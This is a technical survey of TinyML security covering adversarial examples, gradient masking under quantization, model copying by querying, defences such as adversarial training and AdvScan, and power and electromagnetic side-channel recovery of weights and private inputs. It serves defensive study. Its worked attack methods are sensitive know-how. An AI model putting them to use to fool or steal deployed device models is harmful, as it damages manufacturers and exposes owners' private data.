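Locked flash and signed updates protect the model's files, but they don't control what reaches the sensor. An attacker can leave the device alone and give it an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. With $F$ for the model, $x$ for the original input and $\delta$ for the change, the attacker needs

$$F(x+\delta) \neq F(x) \quad\text{where}\quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every value } i$$

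The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change hard to notice. Researchers often set it to 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. Some attacks instead limit the total size of the change or the number of altered pixels. An attacker can deliver the change through a false sensor signal, such as a laser aimed at a microphone, but the weakness is in the model.

### Calculating the change

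Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. An attacker does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input to increase the error. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $L$ is the error, and its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how much the error changes with each input value. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so it moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error.

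Suppose a detector takes four pixels as input and reports "person" when the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 1.5x_3 - 3x_4 - 0.7$ is above zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.02 reduces the score by lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising the others.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Person |
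| Altered | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.42 | −0.05 | No person |

Each change is tiny, but they all move the score in the same direction, so the total shift is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.02 × 7.5 = 0.15. A 96-by-96 colour picture has 27,648 values, so if the weights averaged 0.01 in absolute value, the same $\varepsilon$ would allow a shift of about 5.5.

In a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

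$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

Clipping pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. For example, suppose a one-pixel model has the score $x + 3\max(0,\, 0.52 - x)$ and reports "person" when the score is above 0.525. The pixel starts at 0.55 and may move by up to 0.05. FGSM moves it to 0.50 in one step, which raises the score to 0.56, so the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches 0.52 on the third step, where the score is also 0.52 and the model no longer reports "person".

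Both methods need the model's weights or a copy of the model, but other attacks need only its outputs. ZOO slightly raises and lowers one input value and estimates the gradient from the change in the confidence scores, while the Square Attack tries random squares of noise and keeps those that lower the correct class's score. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only hard labels, meaning the predicted class without any scores. They start with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and search for a smaller change that still causes an error.

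### What rounding does to gradients

Quantization turns the smooth curves inside a network into staircases. With a step of 0.02, every value between 0.11 and 0.13 becomes 0.12. The slope is zero on the flat part of a stair and undefined at its edge. An attacker who estimates slopes from small differences gets answers like these:

| Input moves from | Output changes by | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
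| 0.1150 to 0.1152 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1299 to 0.1301 | 0.02 | 100 |

Without rounding, the slope would be 1 in both places. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) estimated gradients this way for a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Zeros made up 70.2% of the estimated values at full precision, 72.7% with 16-bit integers and 88.2% with 8-bit integers.

This effect, called gradient masking, can make a model look robust because the attacker's search stalls, even though slightly altered inputs can still fool the model. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns of a false sense of security, since an attacker can search for such inputs on a smooth full-precision model and use them on the quantized one.

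Masking also doesn't stop an attacker who rebuilds the model file in floating point. Butt and colleagues did this and cut their emotion classifier's accuracy to zero. They got the same result with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which combines several strong methods, and with three kinds of compression: integer, 16-bit floating point, and a mixed method that rounds some values only while the model runs.

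### Are int8 models harder to fool?

Costa and Pinto ran ten attacks on three networks small enough for microcontrollers: a CIFAR-10 classifier, a person detector and a coffee-plant disease detector. They chose attack settings meant to push the full-precision models' accuracy below random guessing, then reused them on the integer versions. This somewhat favours the integer models, because the attacks were not tuned for them.

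The table shows the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack. For the last column, the researchers made the altered pictures with the full-precision model and then ran the int8 model on them.

| Attack | Full precision | int8, attacked directly | int8, transferred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | – |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, limit on total change | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
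| Square, limit per pixel | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

ZOO failed on the int8 model without altering any pixels, presumably because its estimated gradients were zero. But the images it made using the full-precision model cut the int8 model's accuracy to 39.6%. The Square Attack showed the same pattern. Much of the int8 model's apparent protection was therefore masking. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which don't use scores, fooled both versions about equally often.

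The attacks needed larger changes on the int8 model, about seven times as large in total for the Boundary Attack. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantization moves inputs further from the boundary between classes, but their AutoAttack results suggest that the Boundary Attack failed to find much smaller changes that would have worked. AutoAttack images made with the full-precision model cut int8 accuracy to 9.8%, with an average change one eighth the size of the Boundary Attack's.

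Quantization seems to stop input changes that barely cross the decision boundary. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works, left the full-precision model at 6.6% accuracy and the int8 model at 78.4%. AutoAttack's changes were about twice as large and worked almost as well after quantization. An attacker can therefore overcome most of the protection by making changes a little larger than necessary.

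Costa and Pinto also report that the gradients of the full-precision and integer models point in unrelated directions for two of the three tasks. That is hard to believe for the 16-bit version, because PGD images made with the full-precision CIFAR-10 model fooled the 16-bit model just as well. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of models that classify brain signals, found almost perfectly aligned gradients. Under PGD, its full-precision and simulated int8 models were 22.8% and 22.6% accurate, and attacks made for one worked on the other. These models ran on a board much more powerful than a microcontroller.

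Earlier results disagree about how much quantization protects a model against adversarial examples, although the 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues describes them as consistent. In one study, quantized models performed within 5% of the originals, which suggests that quantization makes little difference. In another, they resisted over 98% of the adversarial examples given to the originals, which suggests nearly complete protection. The difference may depend on how far each attack pushed its inputs past the decision boundary.

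### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who can't read the model from flash can still copy it by querying it. Suppose a model has one input between 0 and 1 and reports "person" above a hidden threshold. Testing the midpoint and halving the interval each time finds the threshold to within 0.001 in ten queries. A real network's decision boundary is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions, so the attacker collects many outputs and trains a new network to reproduce them.

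In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) copied the CIFAR-10 classifier and the person detector from the TinyML benchmark by querying them. A separate microcontroller replaced the camera, fed in pictures and read the answers from an output pin, receiving only the predicted class (a hard label) for each picture. After 50,000 queries, the researchers used the pictures and answers to fine-tune large networks that already recognised everyday objects. The copies agreed with the original CIFAR-10 model on about 83% of pictures and with the person detector on 79% to 82%.

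They then ran FGSM and PGD on the copies, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested the resulting images on the original models. PGD cut the int8 CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The copy was useful even though its predictions differed from the original's on one image in six, because the attack only requires the two models to have roughly the same decision boundary.

The time needed for 50,000 queries depends on the board:

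| Board | CIFAR-10 classifier | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

These are estimates based on the average time of 1,000 queries. On the fastest board, the camera limits the speed. It takes 30 pictures a second, so 50,000 pictures take 28 minutes.

Huckelberry and colleagues compare this with 9.3 to 67.8 hours for the faster version of the Square Attack, which also needs confidence scores. If those times cover the same 1,000 test pictures, the attack needs about 1,000 queries per picture. Copying therefore needs fewer queries only for someone who wants to alter more than about 50 pictures, but the copy can be reused on other units with the same model.

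The queries came from the original training data, which an attacker usually won't have. Similar pictures from elsewhere might produce a worse copy. An attacker could also try to copy a keyword spotter without opening the device, by playing one clip a second for 14 hours, although echoes and background noise would make some answers unreliable.

### Is the attack specific to quantized hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues say their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Their results for the full-precision models don't support that.

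| Model | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, int8 | PGD | 85.3% | 38.0% | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | PGD | 84.8% | 40.2% | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, int8 | FGSM | 85.3% | 50.0% | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | FGSM | 84.8% | 51.1% | 33.7 |
| Person detector, int8 | PGD | 86.1% | 75.7% | 10.4 |
| Person detector, full precision | PGD | 86.5% | 74.4% | 12.1 |
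| Person detector, int8 | FGSM | 86.1% | 73.4% | 12.7 |
| Person detector, full precision | FGSM | 86.5% | 75.5% | 11.0 |

The copying attack did about the same damage at both precisions. With only 1,000 test pictures, chance could explain the small gaps, and one of the four is in the opposite direction. The competing attacks were less consistent. The Square Attack with a per-pixel limit lowered the full-precision CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 82.2 points but the int8 model's by only 5.2. The copying attack therefore ranks well on int8 mainly because the Square Attack and ZOO do badly there. It avoids the rounding by working on a smooth copy, and the results don't show that it exploits the rounding.

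Another problem with the comparison is that the competing results come from Costa and Pinto, who trained their own models and used different limits. The copying attack could change each value by up to 0.03, while the reported change was 0.01 for the Square Attack with a limit per pixel and 0.08 for the Boundary Attack. The comparison also omits Costa and Pinto's transferred pictures. Those from the Square Attack cut int8 accuracy to 29.9% with a third of the copying attack's limit, although making them required the full-precision model's scores.

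The person detector lost 12.7 points at most. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a model with two classes has a simpler boundary, so an attacker has to change each input more to cross it. This seems unlikely to be the main reason. In Costa and Pinto's tests, AutoAttack images made with the full-precision weights cut an int8 person detector's accuracy from 91.0% to 2.2%, although the largest change to any value in an image averaged less than 0.005. A poor copy is a better explanation, since the best one was only 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the original. Agreement of 82% is also less impressive with two classes than with ten, because random guessing between two classes would already agree about half the time.

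Even so, a developer who tests an int8 model only with direct attacks that use its scores will overestimate its robustness.

### Moving an attack from a PC to a board

Most attackers would calculate altered inputs on a PC. In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) made FGSM inputs on a PC and tested them on two boards. A Raspberry Pi, which is much more powerful than a microcontroller, classified handwritten digits, and an ESP32 microcontroller with 520 KB of working memory recognised three gestures.

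| Limit per value | Digits misclassified, Raspberry Pi | Gestures misclassified, ESP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| 0.1 | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| About 0.3 | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| 0.9 | Not tested | 95.8% |

The highest rates require very large changes to the inputs. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.9 lets the attacker replace almost the whole signal. The gesture model misclassified about 7.6% of its test data without an attack, so the 12.2% rate at the lowest limit may include ordinary mistakes.

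Each board ran the same model as the PC in a different file format, with no change in accuracy, so the attacks that Shah and colleagues describe as transferring to smaller devices were likely to keep working. The experiment is still a useful check that conversion and a small processor give no protection by themselves. Shah and colleagues also copied both models through queries. The copy of the digit model was 90% accurate, against 99.3% for the original, and the copy of the gesture model was 69.2% accurate, against 92.4%.

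### Altered numbers and altered objects

In these experiments, the researchers changed the numbers that reach the model, which Huckelberry and colleagues did by replacing the camera. Someone who can replace the camera in a neighbour's doorbell has little need for an adversarial example, because they can send the model a picture of an empty porch. A more realistic attacker would buy a doorbell, copy its model at home, and design an object that fools other doorbells of the same type. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest a sticker that hides a car from a parking detector, or a pattern on clothing that hides a person, but they didn't test either.

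An altered object has to work at different distances, angles and light levels, and the attacker usually can't change the background. Fine patterns also disappear at low resolution, so if a person covers 230 pixels of a small picture, their shirt can carry only a coarse design. The attacker can partly compensate by calculating the alteration over many random variations of the scene and keeping what works on average.

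An object also has the advantage that its pattern doesn't need to be faint. A sticker can use any colours that people don't find suspicious, which makes rounding less of an obstacle. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested networks that classify ordinary photos. With faint changes across the whole picture, the 2-bit and 4-bit versions stayed more accurate than the 32-bit one, though their accuracy fell faster as the changes grew. Bold patches designed on a 32-bit network still worked at 8, 4 and 2 bits.

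Huckelberry and colleagues' 2024 survey also cites an experiment in which altered physical road signs fooled a network, which gave some wrong answers with 100% confidence. These results make attacks with physical objects plausible for TinyML, but they don't show how often one would work on a microcontroller with a 96-by-96-pixel camera.

### What the defences cost

The table compares four defences. The newest, *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), looks for signs of an attack in the chip's power use. The results come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

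| Defence | Result under attack | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Cost on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Accuracy rises from 9.8% to 73.2% (AutoAttack) | Falls from 87.5% to 81.8% | None |
| Coarser inputs | Accuracy rises from 0% to about 50% (PGD) | Falls from 91% to 66% at one bit per value | Very little |
| Hidden scores | Blocks ZOO and the Square Attack, but not copying | Unchanged | None |
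| AdvScan | 40 missed attacks in 318,400 inputs, both ordinary and altered | Unchanged | About 1.6 ms, 10 KB of memory and a measuring circuit |

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training process. For each batch of examples, the software uses PGD to find harmful changes, then adjusts the weights to give the right answers anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

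Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. All the extra work happens before installation, which suits a microcontroller. Costa and Pinto trained the full-precision model this way, and the improvement remained after they quantized it.

But the protection is incomplete. Another strong method, the Carlini-Wagner attack, still cut the protected CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 18.0%, although it needed changes about two and a half times as large as before. The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs also varies by task, from one point for the coffee-plant model to 12.5 points for the person detector. A doorbell's owner would notice those extra mistakes every day, even if nobody ever attacked the device.

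Training methods that need less computation can make a model look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation trains a model on the smoothed probabilities of another model, so that its outputs change less sharply with the input. This raised int8 accuracy under AutoAttack to 65.7%, but accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 5.0%, no better than that of an undefended model. This suggests that distillation mostly masked the gradients. Developers should therefore test a defence with several kinds of attack, including transferred ones.

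Input filters are meant to remove the attacker's change before the input reaches the model. One simple filter, tested by Butt and colleagues, makes the inputs coarser. At one bit per value, pixels of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 all become 0, so changing a pixel of 0.18 by 0.01, the limit in their tests, has no effect. Only pixels within 0.01 of the cutoff at 0.5 can flip. An attacker with a larger limit could flip many more, so the 50% result applies only to very faint changes. The loss on ordinary pictures was also worse for darker-skinned faces.

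Feature Squeezing reduces a picture's colour depth and smooths it, then compares the model's outputs for the original and filtered versions. A large difference suggests an attack. This takes a second inference, so the Arduino keyword spotter described earlier would need about 646 milliseconds per one-second clip instead of 323. PixelDefend rebuilds each picture with a separate generative network, which was so large that Costa and Pinto could test it only on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. They found that both filters removed small changes well but failed as the changes grew. They used only attack pictures made for the undefended models, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows about the filter.

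If the rest of the product needs only the chosen class, hiding the scores removes the easiest source of gradient estimates without any loss of function. It isn't enough by itself, because attacks can succeed with hard labels alone. Huckelberry and colleagues copied their models this way, and the Boundary Attack cut the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's int8 classifier to 6.5%.

A query limit would help protect a device that runs only occasionally, but it does little for a detector that normally runs once a second. Such a detector makes 86,400 decisions a day, more than the whole copying attack needs.

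### Detecting attacks from power use

AdvScan relies on adversarial examples producing unusual activity inside the network, which slightly changes the chip's power use. Before deployment, the developer runs about a hundred ordinary inputs for each class and records the power use during the network's last layer. One recording becomes the template for that class, and the others show how much ordinary recordings differ from it. During operation, the detector compares each new recording with the template for the class the model predicted.

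Suppose ordinary recordings of "yes" have an average correlation of 0.95 with the template and a standard deviation of 0.01. A new recording with a correlation of 0.945 is within the usual range, but one with a correlation of 0.90 is five standard deviations below average, so the detector raises an alarm.

Paul and Zuzak tested three small models on two microcontrollers, using FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. They report no false alarms, but their threshold would flag about one in 100,000 ordinary inputs if the statistical assumptions hold. A device that runs once a second would then raise nearly one false alarm a day. Unusual but harmless inputs, such as an unfamiliar accent, might cause more.

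When the chip did both the measurement and the analysis, a decision took about 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.96 for inference alone. That inference time is surprisingly short, since Huckelberry and colleagues' query times work out to about a quarter of a second per CIFAR-10 picture on a similar processor. Paul and Zuzak's figure may cover only their smallest model or part of a network. For a slower model, an extra 1.6 milliseconds would hardly matter. If the chip sends the recording to a second processor instead, the estimated total is 13 to 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection.

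Results from the much faster external converter may not apply to the on-chip version. The detector looks for a pattern that repeats about 26 million times a second, but the chips' own converters take only about 5 million samples a second, so they can record the pattern only as a slower alias.

Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker starts with a large change to the input and shrinks it until the alarm stops. In 500 runs for each type of attack, the model always gave the right answer again by the time the alarm stopped. But a better attacker would search for an input that both fools the model and produces normal activity in the last layer. Butt and colleagues note that many earlier defences seemed robust until researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

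A manufacturer would also have to calibrate the detector for each combination of chip and model, and recalibrate it after a model update or as the chip ages. For a keyword model with twelve outputs, each calibration requires about 1,200 clips. The added measuring circuit could also help someone who opens the device, because power measurements can reveal the model.

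## What power use and radio emissions reveal

A locked debug port can stop an attacker from reading the weights, but the chip still multiplies by them during every inference. Each multiplication takes time, draws current and gives off a weak radio signal, all of which depend partly on the numbers involved. An attacker who measures them can work out weights and inputs, and sometimes whether a record was in the training data, without defeating the lock or disturbing the chip.

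### Why power use depends on the data

Inside a chip, each bit is a high or low voltage on a wire. Raising a wire from low to high takes charge from the power supply, so changing many bits draws more current than changing a few. The changing current also creates an electromagnetic field, which a small coil held over the chip can pick up.

On many microcontrollers, the wires that carry data return to zero before each transfer, so the energy of a transfer depends on the number of ones in the value, its Hamming weight. The number 43 is 101011 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 4. If the wires still hold an earlier value, the energy depends instead on the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change. Going from 43 to 44 (101100 in binary) changes three bits.

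### Recovering one weight

The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption keys. The attacker runs the model on known inputs and records a trace for each one, meaning the chip's power use or emissions over time. For every possible value of a weight, the attacker then predicts the Hamming weight of each product and checks how closely the predictions follow the measurements. With predictions $h_i$, measurements $t_i$ and averages $\bar h$ and $\bar t$, the correlation is

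$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Suppose the secret weight is 43, and the power reading is ten units, plus two for each 1 in the binary product, plus a little noise. The last four columns show the predicted number of 1s for four candidate weights.

| Input | Measured power | 42 | 43 | 45 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
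| 1 | 18.3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 22.1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 19.6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 18.2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | −0.59 | 0.995 | 0.20 | 0.995 |

The correct weight, 43, stands out from 42 and 45 even though they are close in value. It ties with 86, because doubling a binary number moves its bits one place to the left without changing how many are ones. The two can be told apart once the chip adds the product to another number. With an input of 1, adding 5 gives 48 for a weight of 43 and 91 for a weight of 86, and these sums have two and five ones in binary.

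Real traces are much noisier, so the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of them. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of traces required.

### From layers to weights

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) first demonstrated this kind of attack on neural networks in microcontrollers in *CSI Neural Network*. They tested an 8-bit ATmega328P, whose package they opened to get a cleaner signal, and a 32-bit Cortex-M3. Their networks had fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

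They first looked at the shape of a trace, where each neuron appears as a run of multiplications followed by its activation function, the step that makes the network non-linear. An attacker can therefore count the neurons by eye, and can identify the activation function from its timing. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds. Two smoother functions, tanh and sigmoid, averaged about 185 and 189 microseconds, but their times varied differently with the input.

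The attack then used correlation to recover the networks' floating-point weights to about two decimal places, with about 1,000 traces in each test. In one case, it returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89.

The boundaries between layers are harder to see. To find them, the researchers tested whether a neuron's multiplications matched the network's original inputs or the outputs of the neurons they had just recovered. Once they had recovered a whole layer, they could calculate its outputs and use them as the known inputs for the next layer.

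The attack needed about twice as many measurements on the Cortex-M3, but taking 200 more took less than a minute. The largest network shown had only three hidden layers, with 6, 5 and 5 neurons. The device also sent a signal when each computation started and stopped, which a real product wouldn't do.

### Recovering weights from timing

The attacks in *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) needed much less analysis. They targeted a Cortex-M0+, a custom chip with a RISC-V processor and the same 8-bit chip, mainly by measuring how long each operation took. Ordinary ReLU code takes a different number of processor cycles for positive and negative numbers, so its timing reveals the sign of the neuron's sum.

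In one example, a neuron has a bias (a constant added to the sum) of 108. The attacker sets every input except one to zero and raises that one from 0 to 255. If its weight is −3, the neuron computes $108 - 3x$, and the timing changes at $x = 36$. This gives only the ratio between the bias and the weight. But other inputs to the same neuron change the timing at 108, 18, 16 and 14, and only a bias of 108 fits all of these with whole-number weights in the permitted range. To measure positive weights, the attacker first uses another input to push the sum below zero.

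The researchers recovered a two-layer network for handwritten digits with no error when its weights were integers, and to within 1% when they were floating-point numbers. Quantization helped the attacker because it left few possible weights to distinguish. The attack requires exact control of the network's inputs, perhaps by replacing the sensor.

### Reading private inputs

If the attacker already has the weights, the same measurements can reveal an unknown input. The input changes with each inference, so the attacker can't average over many traces. But a fully connected first layer multiplies the same input by a different weight for every neuron. Batina and colleagues split a single trace into these multiplications and treated each as a separate measurement. They needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably, and recommend the attack for networks with 40 or more neurons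 in the first layer.

Maji and colleagues recovered photographs from a chip's power use as it prepared them for the network by dividing each pixel value by 255. On the 8-bit chip, the division code does an extra subtraction for every 1 bit in the answer, which appears as a double peak in the power trace. This let them read the answer bit by bit and reconstruct the pictures exactly. The Cortex-M0+ leaked information similarly, but the RISC-V chip didn't, because its hardware divider always takes 32 cycles.

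A doorbell that never uploads its pictures could therefore reveal them to someone measuring its power use. This is much harder than stealing the model, which an attacker can do with a bought unit because it contains the same weights. To get the owner's pictures, the attacker has to measure the owner's device while it is in use.

### Finding where a neuron switches on

To remove the timing leak, Maji and colleagues rewrote ReLU to always take the same time. The new code creates a pattern of all ones for a positive number or all zeros for a negative one, then uses it to keep or erase the number. The two patterns differ as much as possible in Hamming weight (number of ones), so the timing fix created a clear difference in power use, which the researchers could detect after about 25 measurements.

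X-Cube-AI, STMicroelectronics' tool for putting neural networks on microcontrollers, uses a constant-time ReLU of this type. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) attacked it on a Cortex-M7 in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*. They sorted electromagnetic traces into two groups, one for neurons that were on and one for neurons that were off, without knowing in advance which was which.

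The attacker takes one input that turns a neuron on and another that leaves it off, then repeatedly tests the midpoint to find where the neuron switches. At that point its weighted sum is zero. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 + 4x_2 - 8$. It switches at (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the line through those points is $x_1 + 2x_2 - 4 = 0$. This gives the attacker the weights and the bias at half their true size. The recovered weights in the next layer come out twice as large, so the network's output stays the same.

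The method handled types of layer that earlier query-based attacks couldn't, and the attacker needed only hard labels from the model's output.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 5,234 | About 400,000 | 88.4% |
| Fully connected network | 1,721,802 | About 67 million | 93.2% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the same MobileNet queries and labels agreed with the original on only 21.1% of pictures. The queries were random numbers, so the labels gave little information about how the model classifies real photographs. Huckelberry and colleagues got about 83% agreement with their image classifier from labels alone, but they used the original training pictures. Side-channel measurements are therefore especially useful to a thief who has no suitable data.

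The results in the table are for an attacker who can always tell whether a neuron is on. In the real measurements, a single trace showed this correctly 85.9% of the time. Finding one switching point takes about 40 such readings, so with one trace per reading, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.2%. A majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each reading to 99.9% and the chance of a correct switching point to 96%.

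With 13 traces per query, the MobileNet attack would need about 5 million measurements. At ten measurements per second, that would take six days, and attacking the larger network would take nearly three years. Coqueret and colleagues tested only floating-point networks. An attacker couldn't locate the switching points as precisely with int8 inputs, which have just 256 levels.

### Int8 weights on a graphics processor

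In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 int8 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. They typically needed about 100,000 traces, while an earlier attack on the same kind of processor needed millions. They made the task easier by setting three of every four inputs to zero, so that each result depended on only one weight.

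Part of the improvement should also work on microcontrollers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a single trace contains many measurements of each weight. Combining three of these measurements reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to about 10,000. A microcontroller should also be an easier target than a graphics processor because it does only one or a few multiplications at a time, rather than many at once, so the signal from each is easier to isolate.

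Horvath and colleagues also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card running a language model from one metre away and through glass. A microcontroller's emissions are unlikely to be detectable at that range, because it typically uses a few thousandths of a watt, while such a card uses hundreds of watts.

### Why a whole network is hard to copy

Batina and colleagues expected the effort of an attack to grow only in proportion to the network's size. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested this by simulating attacks on complete, trained image classifiers. They gave the attacker the noise-free Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running sum, an advantage no real attacker could have.

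| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

For the classifiers, success meant matching the original model's accuracy. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. The computing time for the failed ResNet-18 attack would have cost over $5,000. Even 150,000 traces weren't enough to recover every weight of the small classifier exactly.

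One reason is rounding. These networks used 16-bit floating point, in which the numbers just above 8 are 0.0078 apart. Adding a product of 0.002 or 0.003 to a running sum of 8 leaves it at 8, so measuring the sum cannot distinguish the two products.

The other reason is that a classifier discards information as it processes an input. Values in the deeper layers vary less, and many are zero, so they give the attacker little to correlate. A weight whose input is always zero leaves no trace. Realistic pictures worked much better than random inputs because they produced more varied values in the deeper layers. For each weight in VGG-11, the researchers also had to choose the position in the picture where its inputs varied most.

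Noise makes these attacks harder. When its standard deviation was equivalent to 4 bits, the attack on the small classifier needed about 200,000 traces, and at 8 bits it needed about 400,000. At 16 bits, 800,000 traces weren't enough.

Qaiss and colleagues estimated realistic noise at 850 bits. At that level, 12.24 million traces were not enough to fully recover even the first layer of a standard image classifier. The attack recovered the exact values of only 33.9% of the weights in that layer and 1.7% in the second.

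This is strong evidence against claims that success on a few weights will scale to a whole network. The noise estimate is less general because it comes from an earlier attack on a graphics processor. Kraken has since presented a better way to measure such processors, though only with specially chosen inputs and a small network.

### Why an approximate copy is easier

A neural network with slightly wrong weights can still work, whereas an encryption key with one wrong bit is useless. Many errors disappear as data pass through the network. If a neuron's sum is negative with both the correct and the wrong weight, ReLU turns both sums into zero. Rounding removes other small differences.

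The copy of the small classifier made from 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original. Adversarial examples made with the copy fooled the original about as often as those made with the exact weights. A thief who wants to sell or attack the model would therefore gain almost nothing from having the exact weights.

Even a partial copy of a model is useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed to match the original model's accuracy.

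### What changes with int8

Qaiss and colleagues left integer models for future work but suggested that these might be easier to attack, and there are good reasons to agree. A microcontroller adds int8 products in a 32-bit integer, so even the smallest product changes the sum. An int8 weight also has only 255 possible values, compared with roughly 35,000 in the range they searched for 16-bit floating point.

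Their attack sometimes confused a weight with its negative, because changing the sign of a floating-point number changes only one bit. Changing the sign of an integer in the usual format changes many bits. Maji and colleagues applied correlation to integer multiplications on their 8-bit chip and recovered both the sign and the size of a weight.

Small errors can also disappear in an int8 model. Suppose a wrong weight changes a sum from 5,000 to 5,003, and the chip divides by 64 to fit the result in 8 bits. Both sums become 78, so the next layer receives the same number.

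The loss of variety in deep layers doesn't depend on the number format, however, and a small model can still be deep. MobileNetV1, a common choice in TinyML, has 28 layers in its full version, more than ResNet-18. Batina and colleagues needed only about 1,000 traces, so microcontrollers are probably much less noisy than graphics processors, and the ten-million figure shouldn't apply to them. But none of these experiments extracted a complete int8 convolutional network from a microcontroller. A manufacturer should assume that a determined thief can recover the early layers, though how hard the rest would be to copy is uncertain.

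### Membership inference from power traces

Even if a device reports no output, its power use can reveal whether a record was in its model's training data. Sanjaya and Mishra trained shadow models, as in ordinary membership inference, and ran them on a board identical to the target. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the power traces of training records from those of new records. Most of the useful information came near the end of each run, when the chip compares the final scores.

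They measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random new record, so guessing gives 0.5. If two training records score 0.9 and 0.6 and two new ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the training record scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

The models used quantized weights and ran on two boards, a 32-bit STM32F3 with 40 KB of working memory and an 8-bit XMEGA with 8 KB. These are the results for fully connected networks on the STM32F3, each trained on 2,000 pictures:

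| Pictures | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 photos | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.796 |
| Clothing | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.680 |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 92.2% | 0.619 |

The highest AUC comes from a model that is too inaccurate to sell, as it misclassifies four out of five new pictures. The simple rule described earlier, which guesses "member" whenever the model is right, would succeed 87% of the time on that model, compared with 83% for the power attack. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified pictures, the AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.685. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from detecting whether the model was right.

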